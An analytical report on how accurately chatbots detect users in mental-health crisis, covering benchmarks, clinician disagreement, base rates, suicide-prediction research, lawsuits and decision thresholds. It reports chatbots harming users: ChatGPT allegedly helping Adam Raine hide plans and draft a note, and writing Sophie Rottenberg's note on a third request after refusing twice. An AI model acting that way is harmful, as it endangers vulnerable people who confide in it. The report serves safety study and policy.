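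Safety classifiers can miss risk when users write in a private code. One of Ash's users had a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the thoughts were. When this person later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages because they never mentioned self-harm or suicide. The model that wrote the replies decoded the messages and gave crisis resources. Presumably it could do so only because the user had explained the code, so a chatbot without that explanation would also have missed the risk.

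K-Bench and DistressBench use only English, and DistressBench also assumes American crisis services. Their scores may not hold for somebody who writes in Polish or switches between Spanish and English in one sentence. OpenAI draws on clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, but in October 2025 it published safety results without breaking them down by language.

People who write English in unusual ways may also be missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues removed source posts whose length or reading level fell outside a normal range. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it may also exclude posts by people who are manic, exhausted or writing in a second language. K-Bench is better in this respect because it includes, by design, patients whose thinking was mildly or badly disorganised.

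In DistressBench, models scored about 71% both for users under 18 and for adults. However, the teenagers' conversations differed from the adults' mainly in how they presented the situation, and the checklists rarely required different kinds of help for teenagers. The test therefore shows little about whether the advice would have suited a 14-year-old.

Tests made up largely of crises can't reveal much about false alarms either. Every user in DistressBench is in distress, so a program that flagged everybody would never be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, and presents a new benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. The 594 ordinary conversations in the Ash sample are better evidence about false alarms in real use than any of the simulations.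 The judge wrongly flagged five of them, almost as many as the six true cases in the sample.

### From a conversation to a person

The Ash audit and these benchmarks all assess the content of conversations. A company that wants to relax its rules for adults with "no mental health problems" needs to know about the person's mental health, which is harder to check. Clinicians can tell from a transcript whether software recognised a crisis, but checking a depression score inferred from a month of chats requires evidence from outside those chats, which researchers seldom have.

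Even a fairly good estimate of severity would be a poor basis for sorting individual users. In the illustrative example of an invented company with 10,000 users, the company found 315 of its 500 most depressed users by giving everybody a questionnaire whose scores had a correlation of 0.89 with true severity. Suppose it instead has software estimate severity from chat logs, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with true severity. That correlation would please a researcher comparing groups of people, but if the company again flags the top 5% of users, it finds only about 120 of the 500 most depressed, and about 380 of its 500 flags are wrong.

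Delusional users may be even harder to identify from text, because someone certain of a false belief can write about it calmly, fluently and cheerfully. Allan Brooks wrote to ChatGPT for three weeks about a mathematical discovery he believed he had made, and anyone trying to tell whether he was deluded first had to check whether the mathematics was sound.

Software should be able to recognise some lasting risk factors without inference when users state them. Judd and colleagues took seven such factors from a large review of research on suicide, including a past attempt, a stay in a psychiatric hospital and a diagnosis of depression. But most users with such a history have no reason to mention it in an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, so a company that relied on disclosures would mostly identify people who tend to confide in chatbots.

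Predicting what somebody will do is even harder, for people as well as software. Vowels and colleagues cite research in which clinicians predicted later suicide attempts better than chance but missed many of them, and most of the patients they expected to make an attempt did not. The near-perfect K-Bench scores are for judging risk from what a patient expresses during the conversation, and the benchmark does not test prediction.

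### When the experts disagree

All of these accuracy figures depend on labels that people supplied or approved, and those people do not always agree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental-health situations. They agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Because they were rating replies, these figures do not show how well clinicians agree about which users are at risk.

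| What clinicians had to decide | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the conversation involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and did Ash offer resources? | Stamatis and colleagues | 97% |
| Did the reply meet a criterion for recognising distress? | Rein and colleagues | 75% |
| Was the reply desirable? | OpenAI | 71–77% |
| Was the suicide risk absent, low, high or imminent? | Vowels and colleagues | 66% |

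The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because people agree less often by chance with four options than with two. Still, the clinicians agreed well about whether a subject came up and much less well about how serious it was. In K-Bench, their disagreements were most often between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent. A company that alerts relatives only in imminent cases would have to set its threshold between those two levels.

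Raters agreed least about single messages. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of each of 492 chatbot turns, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa of about 0.03). For the final replies in the same conversations, kappa was 0.64. The researchers withdrew the single-turn ratings. The psychologists in the Sword Health study also had trouble deciding at which turn a risk began.

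A simple model gives an idea of what this does to claims of accuracy. Suppose that every reply really is either desirable or undesirable, and that each clinician judges it correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

a² + (1 − a)²

If two clinicians agree 74% of the time, the middle of OpenAI's range, then *a*, the share of cases each judges correctly, is about 0.85. A flawless system marked against one such clinician would score about 85%. A system that scored 95% would be repeating some of that clinician's mistakes.

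Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, more often than one clinician alone. This may be why automated judges often agree better with a group of clinicians than the clinicians agree with one another. In K-Bench, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The higher figure doesn't mean GPT-4o is a better clinician, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's ratings.

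A majority vote among clinicians corrects only the mistakes they make independently. If some clinicians believe a remark like Joan's always calls for a crisis line and others think a gentle question is enough, the majority label records which belief was more common in that group. Another company could recruit different clinicians, get different labels and report a different accuracy for the same software.

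Wrong labels distort a detector's test results more when crises are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are crises, and that a clinician labels all 10 correctly but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 990 as crises. About 20 conversations now have a crisis label. A perfect detector flags only the 10 real crises, so its measured sensitivity is about 50%, even though the clinician labelled 99% of the conversations correctly.

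Clinicians' mistakes can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If the clinicians who read the 600 Ash conversations missed one well-hidden case, and the judge missed it too, the judge's sensitivity was six out of seven, or 86%, rather than 100%.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as the same people or programs do the marking. When Rein and colleagues had three different language models regrade the replies, the scores fell by 4.5 points on average, but the order of the 25 models hardly changed. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 model scored 91% for desired behaviour on an automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is more convincing than the 91%, which depends on whose definition of desired behaviour the test uses. A company can use results like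 these to choose the better of two detectors, but to set a threshold it has to know how many people the detector will miss.

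## What a flag means when crises are rare

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the users it flags, because so few users are in crisis in any one week. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap.

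OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially, but it gave no new rates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, or in its May announcement of safety summaries. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November paper about people with mental-health problems who turn to chatbots for support, still cites the 0.15% estimate. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 900 million in February to more than 1.2 billion in December, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

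In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI explained that a system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". If such a test had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about one in 100 positive results would be correct.

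### Working out how many flags are right

Let π be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The chance that a randomly chosen user is in crisis and gets a flag is *s*π. The chance that the user is not in crisis and gets a flag anyway is (1 − *c*)(1 − π). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first of these as a share of the two together:

PPV = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π))

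This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition given some evidence. Suppose a company has one million weekly users, 0.15% of whom are in crisis, and a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Both accuracy figures are illustrative.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
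| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12.5% of the flags are right. At a base rate of 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, the same detector would produce 665 true flags and 9,993 false ones, so about 6% would be right. The invented detector in the first section was much cruder, but 47% of its flags were right because one conversation in ten was a crisis.

The calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a user is in crisis are 1 to 666. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, *s*/(1 − *c*), which is 95 here, raising them to about 1 to 7.

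The likelihood ratio also shows that improving specificity would help more than improving sensitivity. Raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would remove nine in ten false flags and raise the share of flags that are correct to 59%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would raise that share only to 13%.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can be this selective. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects related to suicide and self-harm. But refusing a request is different from flagging a user. Anthropic also wrote the test messages itself and put ambiguous ones, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress, in a separate group, so the 0.075% figure leaves out a kind of message that real users often send.

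By overall accuracy, the illustrative detector scores 98.99%, less than the 99.85% for a program that never flagged anybody.

About one unflagged user in 13,000 is in crisis, which is roughly a twentieth of the average risk. This difference fades within days as people's circumstances change.

One in eight is also an average over all flags, and a score that barely passes the threshold is weaker evidence than the average flag. Joan's conversation scored 0.78, against a threshold of 0.70. Suppose half the conversations in the classifier's training set were crises, and 78% of those with her score were. The odds of a crisis in that set were even before scoring, so a score of 0.78 multiplies the odds by about 3.5. If the odds start at 1 to 666 instead, the same score raises them to about 1 to 188, or a 0.5% chance. An engineer who read her score as a 78% chance of a crisis would overestimate it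 by a factor of about 150.

### A billion users, every week

With one billion weekly users, the same detector would correctly flag 1,425,000 people a week, wrongly flag 9,985,000 and miss 75,000. If checking each flag took five minutes, the company would need almost 24,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's actual workload depends on its detectors and on which flags it sends to people. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

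One argument for a binary gate is that 99% of people who are not in crisis get no flag in any given week. A company could therefore relax its rules for nearly everyone and still treat most expressed crises strictly.

Over a year, however, the false flags add up. If each week's mistakes were independent, about 41% of the people who were never in crisis would get at least one false flag in 52 weeks. The real share would be lower, because a detector tends to repeat its mistakes on the same people. For example, an accountant might never be flagged, while a crime writer might be flagged every week and so effectively be in the strict tier permanently.

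### Ash's detector in a general chatbot

The accuracy figures so far are invented, but real figures from the audit of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, lead to much the same result. In the random sample of 600 conversations, the judge that Stamatis and colleagues used flagged 11 conversations and was right about 6 of them, or 55%. They had set it to catch as many cases as possible, because clinicians would read whatever it flagged.

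About 1% of those conversations involved risk. At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 1,500 true flags and about 8,400 false ones per million, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is rough because the sample had only six true cases. The low ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity would give 4%, and the high ends 33%.

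Ash's base rate is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, so the 15% would apply to users only if each of them had one conversation a week. If each had twenty, and one flag was enough to put a user in the strict tier, independent mistakes would in a week falsely flag about 16% of the users who were not in crisis. Only 1% of the flagged users would then be in crisis. That share would be between 1% and 15% if the mistakes fell repeatedly on the same people.

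The base rate is even lower for single messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, about 4.5% of flags for suicidal thoughts or intent would be correct, and about 1% of flags for psychosis or mania.

On the other hand, a detector might have higher specificity in a general chatbot than in Ash. People go to Ash to talk about their mental health, so even its safe conversations often express sadness and fear. Much of ChatGPT's traffic is about topics like code and recipes, which a detector should rarely flag. A company would have to measure specificity on its own traffic, since a figure from another product could be too high or too low.

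### What the base rate counts

The base rate itself is hard to measure. If OpenAI had run the illustrative detector on a million users, it would have flagged 1.14% of them, nearly eight times the true share in crisis. Its analysts could correct for the false flags only if they knew the specificity very precisely. With a true specificity of 99%, they would estimate that 0.04% of users were in crisis if they assumed it was 98.9%, and 0.26% if they assumed it was 99.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, but its announcement does not give the accuracy of the detectors behind its estimates.

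Even a perfect count would cover only what users reveal. Someone who plans to die but asks ChatGPT only for a recipe is not part of the 0.15%. Suppose that for every user who expresses a crisis, another hides one, in line with the rate of denial that Obegi found in interviews. The company with a million users would then have 3,000 people in crisis. Its detector would still catch 1,425 of the 1,500 who express it, and would flag about 15 of the other 1,500 by accident. It would miss 1,560 people instead of 75, and its sensitivity for actual crises would be 48%.

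In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults reported seriously thinking about suicide in the past year, 1.4% reported making a plan and 0.6% reported an attempt. These rates are far above OpenAI's 0.15%, but they cover a year rather than a week. If the adults who made a plan had it in mind for an average of five weeks that year, which is a guess, about 0.13% of all adults would have a plan in any given week. That is close to OpenAI's figure, so the gap between the survey and the chat logs does not by itself show how many users don't tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Even if the rates matched, the two methods could have identified different people.

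The gap is wider for psychosis. In surveys, 7% of people report ever having had a psychotic experience, which is a hundred times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%. Much of the difference must arise because the surveys include even a single mild experience years ago, while OpenAI counted possible emergencies. But some users with delusions will also not have mentioned them in their chats that week.

The base rate therefore depends heavily on how the company defines "vulnerable". The last column of this table gives the illustrative detector's results for each definition.

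| Who counts as vulnerable | Base rate | People per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania emergency, this week | 0.07% | 700 | 6% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, this week | 0.15% | 1,500 | 12.5% |
| Made a suicide plan, past year | 1.4% | 14,000 | 57% |
| Seriously considered suicide, past year | 5% | 50,000 | 83% |
| Any psychotic experience, ever | 7% | 70,000 | 88% |
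| Any mental illness, past year | 23% | 230,000 | 97% |

The third, fourth and last rows use the 2023 American survey, whose respondents may differ from ChatGPT's users.

The table is not enough reason for a company to choose a broad definition. The values in its lower rows are much too high, because no detector is likely to have a sensitivity of 95% for a thought somebody had last winter and never typed. A broad definition would also put far more people under the strict rules. Altman wrote of users with "no mental health problems", and if that excludes everybody with a mental illness in the past year, the strict tier would contain nearly a quarter of adults.

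McBain and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, propose counting crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional conversations separately, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Crises need reliable detection, requests for clinical help need accurate answers and good referrals, and emotional conversations need attention to dependence and to the user's age. If every company reported its rates this way, outsiders could at least tell whether two base rates covered the same kind of conversation.

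The definition also determines which flags count as mistakes. Anthropic's classifier is also meant to catch fiction about suicide, so it is correct when it flags a novelist's chapter on the subject. Nearly all of such a system's flags could therefore be correct even if most of the people it flagged were not at risk.

### Predicting suicide in medicine

Psychiatrists have been trying to sort patients by suicide risk for decades, usually with much better information than a chatbot has. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved in that time. Few of the studies had tested many factors together, which left open the possibility that computers could do better.

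*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models that combined factors. Most ranked patients well overall, but their positive predictive value for death by suicide was mostly 1% or less because so few patients died by suicide.

Newer machine-learning models have the same problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Between 6% and 17% of the people the models classed as high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models were no better than the old questionnaires, and not accurate enough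 to screen for risk or to decide which patients should get treatment first. They also rated most of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

Other reviews have been more favourable. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* reports an average positive predictive value of 41% across 46 studies (range 2% to 100%) and describes prediction as good on average. The difference may be partly because this review included suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicide deaths.

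Spittal and colleagues point out that values can also be high because researchers often choose how many cases to put in their data. In one American study in their review, Edgcomb and colleagues tested a model on 600 children from emergency departments. Nearly half had harmed themselves, and 90% of the model's flags were right. If only 1% of the children had harmed themselves, fewer than 10% of the flags would have been right at the same sensitivity and specificity. A chatbot company that tests its detector on equal numbers of crises and ordinary chats will likewise overestimate how often its flags are right in real use, where crises are rare.

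Some models do achieve a high positive predictive value in realistic data, but they miss many cases. In a study of 82,500 American veterans, 60% of the people a model flagged later harmed themselves, and the model had flagged only 27% of all those who did.

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised clinicians to assess each person's needs. It told them not to use risk scales, or broad categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of needs, treatment for risk factors that can change, and aftercare shown to work.

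The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, still recommends asking all patients over 12 in mental-health services about suicidal thoughts. This is compatible with NICE's advice, because a clinician can ask the question without using the answer to decide who gets care.

Recognising an expressed crisis is easier than predicting a death, so the poor results in medicine are weak evidence against crisis detection but much stronger evidence against a permanent tier for users who might one day be at risk. Spittal and colleagues found average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 95 for the illustrative crisis detector. With a ratio of 10 and a base rate of 0.15%, only about 1.5% of flags would be right.

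### When a weak flag is still useful

Defenders of sorting can reply that risk varies between groups. Spittal and colleagues collected one-year rates for six groups. The last column shows how often a flag would be correct in each group if the likelihood ratio were 10.

| Outcome within a year | Group | Base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | General population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
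| Suicide | People discharged from a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm | General population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide | People discharged after self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm | People discharged from a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm | People discharged after self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Suicide is about 200 times as common among people recently discharged after self-harm as in the general population. A model that is of little use for the general public could therefore be informative in a clinic. A general chatbot usually can't identify which users have just left hospital, but when a user mentions it, an ambiguous remark from that person is much stronger evidence of danger than it would otherwise be.

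In an earlier illustration, 5% of users were prone to crises and accounted for half of all crises. The base rate in that group is 1.5%, so 59% of the illustrative detector's flags there would be right, compared with 7% among everybody else. But a company that looked only at the prone group would miss the other half of the crises, because so many more people are at ordinary risk.

A second reply is that a flag doesn't have to be right very often if a wrong one does little harm. When one flag in eight is right, the chatbot approaches seven people who are not in crisis for each one who is. Doctors accept worse odds in American breast screening, where only about one woman in twenty called back after a mammogram turns out to have cancer, because the callback leads to a more accurate test. The chatbot's question to Joan seems reasonable even at a chance of 0.5%.

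This reply justifies doing something for people with a flag, but not doing less for people without one. Clinicians do less when they send a patient home as "low-risk", and NICE wanted them to stop. A chatbot company that relaxes its rules for unflagged users relies on the same kind of label, although it isn't withholding treatment. If it had one billion users, and as many hidden crises as expressed ones, about 1.56 million people in crisis would get the relaxed rules each week.

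## What a missed user and a wrong flag cost

Some people a detector misses come to no harm, because they only ask the chatbot for something like a recipe that week. For others, the looser rules for unflagged users might contribute to a death. A company setting a threshold has to weigh these outcomes against the harm to people it flags by mistake, and nobody has measured most of these harms well.

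### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm Edelson PC wrote, the Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning, and offered to draft a suicide note.

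They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations.

The number of flags is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, or over 2,000 a week. A detector with 99% specificity per chat would wrongly flag about 20 chats a week from anyone who used ChatGPT that much. The 23 very high scores are harder to explain as false alarms, and any threshold up to 90% would have caught them.

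The complaint also describes one clear failure of detection, alleging that the software gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, a score of 0% for self-harm risk. If so, the software probably scored the image without using the months of earlier messages.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, writing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*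 (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two sides disagree about a great deal, but both accounts imply that ChatGPT often detected the danger. Directing Adam to help 100 times would mean it had detected that something was wrong. If OpenAI failed him, the failure was mainly in how ChatGPT responded.

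OpenAI described this kind of failure on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but that its safety training could degrade over a long exchange until it gave an answer that broke its own rules. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single messages and 73.5% in longer dialogues. OpenAI also admitted that some harmful content got through because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

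No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a judge grouped the case with 11 others, including Allan Brooks's, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers in August 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that will probably join the group, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims.

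Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but a chatbot is most likely to harm people who are already at risk.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her best friend found almost 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Her parents, who chose not to sue, gave the log to reporters, so more of the facts are public than in the Raine case.

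NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg mostly used the chatbot for tasks such as finding recipes, writing cover letters and naming a puppy. She also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, it advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and list emergency contacts, and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she called. She later asked it to write a suicide note. It refused twice, but the third time it wrote the note that she left for her parents.

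ChatGPT therefore detected the risk but failed in what it did next. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, points out that it never assessed how likely she was to act. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that it answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. ChatGPT also never explored why she wouldn't tell her therapist, who didn't know she was suicidal.

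Reiley wrote in a New York Times essay, excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), that "Harry didn't kill Sophie" but that AI had catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst. She told NPR that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have confided more in other people and might still be alive. This is plausible, but the log isn't enough to confirm it. According to her mother, Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her condition. Without Harry, she might have told nobody.

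Strictly speaking, the deaths of Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg are not examples of false negatives, because the software apparently recognised the risk in both cases. A binary gate with a perfect detector would have helped them only if its strict rules had also produced better responses. Actual false negatives are harder to study because a user who reveals nothing leaves an ordinary chat log, which nobody has a reason to publish.

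The known cases are also unrepresentative, so they can't show how often a missed user comes to harm. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) reports that chatbots often encouraged self-harm in conversations with the 19 users Stanford researchers studied, and that at least one of those users died by suicide.

### When the chatbot stops talking

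A flag can cause harm even when it is correct. The Raines fault OpenAI for abandoning outright refusals in May 2024, when it told its models not to "change or quit the conversation" if a user brought up suicide. But Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that when a warm, attentive chatbot suddenly gives a scripted refusal, the user may feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to seek help again. They compare this to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which the profession's ethics forbid.

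Their main example is a post by a user of RedNote, a Chinese social network, who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. The warning left the user distressed and isolated. It concerned trauma and a risk of self-harm, so the flag may well have been right, and it may have hurt someone it was meant to protect.

Ni and Yang support their hypothesis with users' own accounts but have no data on what happened to those users afterwards. Nobody has shown how often cutting off a conversation makes a crisis worse, or whether it does so more often than continuing it. But the two complaints are compatible, because a chatbot can refuse to write a suicide note and still continue the conversation.

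There is even less evidence about stigma. A woman who writes about a bad week and gets a crisis banner may conclude that the company considers her unstable. A correct label might hurt somebody like Rottenberg, who saw her illness as a personal failure, more than a wrong label would hurt a healthy person.

### Relatives and the police

Once the company has alerted someone else, it can't take the message back. If Joan was only going into hospital for a routine operation, the alert would give her sister a frightening night, and Joan would have to explain the mistake. A teenager who is distressed about a violent parent could be in more danger after an alert to that parent. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that even setting up alerts could add to a user's stress if the person they nominate as a Trusted Contact doesn't accept.

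Police visits caused by a chatbot's wrong flag are still mostly hypothetical. A former dispatcher writing for Police1 says general chatbots can't call or text 911. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still describes police referrals only for risks to other people. But a worried sister who can't reach Joan may call the police herself.

Contact with the police can be fatal for people who really are ill. The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the case of a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and that OpenAI had killed it. He wanted revenge, and police shot him dead in a confrontation. Nothing in the summary suggests that the police came because a chatbot had flagged him, but a correct flag could lead to a similar encounter.

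Clinicians can sometimes detain a patient who is in danger. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on a 2025 test of chatbots' answers about suicide, described this as putting "a hold on their civil liberties" (Fortune, 2025). He said society had decided that this was acceptable, whereas chatbots mostly put the responsibility back on the person by naming a hotline. Society has made no such decision about software companies, which can't examine anybody and have less information than a doctor would.

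### Who reads the conversation

Human review prevents some wrong alerts, but strangers read the conversation. OpenAI says automated systems can miss intent or nuance, so its trained reviewers look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The company limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. If the illustrative detector from the previous section chose which chats they read, seven out of eight of those users would not be in crisis.

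In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much personal information can be inferred from such conversations. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey, a third of them from people in serious distress. One language model played each person, with instructions to keep personal details private by default, and another played the chatbot. A separate model then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation, severity of depression and use of medication.

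It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and 45% exposed all six. Conversations did not expose more when they were longer or when the user was more distressed. This suggests that a reviewer will learn roughly as much from a wrongly flagged conversation about mental health as from a correctly flagged one.

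The people in this study were simulated, although they disclosed about as much as clients in real counselling transcripts. The conversation also contains what a user disclosed whether or not anybody flags it. A flag adds another reader and perhaps a lasting record, which would probably count as health data under European law even if the flag was wrong.

A lawsuit can expose far more about a user. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit included what the company called "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

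### Users who go quiet

Users may hide a crisis from a chatbot, as many patients do from clinicians, if they expect disclosure to lead to a refusal, a reviewer or a call to a relative. Wilcox notes that a ChatGPT user can open another account without a Trusted Contact. Nobody has published figures on how many users do either.

If what happens after a flag leads even a small share of users to stop mentioning a crisis, the loss could outweigh the benefits of a better detector. The illustrative detector catches 1,425 of the 1,500 users who express a crisis in a week. If one in ten of those 1,500 stopped mentioning it, the detector would catch about 1,280 and miss about 220 instead of 75. A perfect detector would still miss the 150 who said nothing.

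These losses don't appear in the company's statistics. Measured sensitivity stays at 95% because the test includes only people who still express a crisis. The apparent number of crises falls by a tenth, which an executive could easily mistake for progress.

### How sure to be before acting

Let *p* be the probability that a user is a true case. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive, and C_FN the cost of not acting when the user is a true case. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_FP. If it doesn't, its expected cost is *p*C_FN. It should therefore act when

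(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

How likely a crisis must be before a company should act depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrong flag and the harm of a missed user. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to show a helpline number to someone in crisis does 1,000 times as much harm as showing it to someone who doesn't need it. The company should then show the number whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If failing to contact a third party when one is needed does only five times as much harm as contacting one needlessly, the threshold for contact is 1/6, or about 17%.

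A crisis is just as serious whichever measure the company is considering. The ratio is lower for contacting a third party partly because a mistaken call does much more damage than an unnecessary banner. It is also lower because C_FN includes only the harm that the call would prevent, minus any harm that the call does to the person in crisis. If a call would prevent 8 units of harm but cause 3, through a betrayed confidence or a bad encounter with the police, C_FN is 5. If the call would cause 7, C_FN falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. If it would cause more than 8, the company shouldn't make the call even if it is certain that the user is in crisis.

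The table applies the two thresholds to the illustrative figures from the previous section.

| User | Chance of a crisis | Show a helpline? (0.1%) | Contact a third party? (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, if nobody hides a crisis | 0.008% | No | No |
| No flag, if as many people hide a crisis as express one | 0.16% | Yes | No |
| Joan, with a score of 0.78 | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| Average user with a flag | 12.5% | Yes | No |
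| Average user with a flag, after a review that multiplies the odds by 10 | 59% | Yes | Yes |

The average flag has a 1 in 7 chance of being correct, just short of the 1 in 5 needed to justify calling a relative. A reviewer would only need to make up that difference, which is a good argument for having a person check each case before Trusted Contact sends a notice.

If hidden crises are as common as expressed ones, even users without a flag are above the threshold for showing the helpline number. Under the rule, the company should then show the number to everybody, and it doesn't need a detector for that decision. But people who see the same banner every day will stop reading it, so the ratio of harms might not stay at 1 to 1,000.

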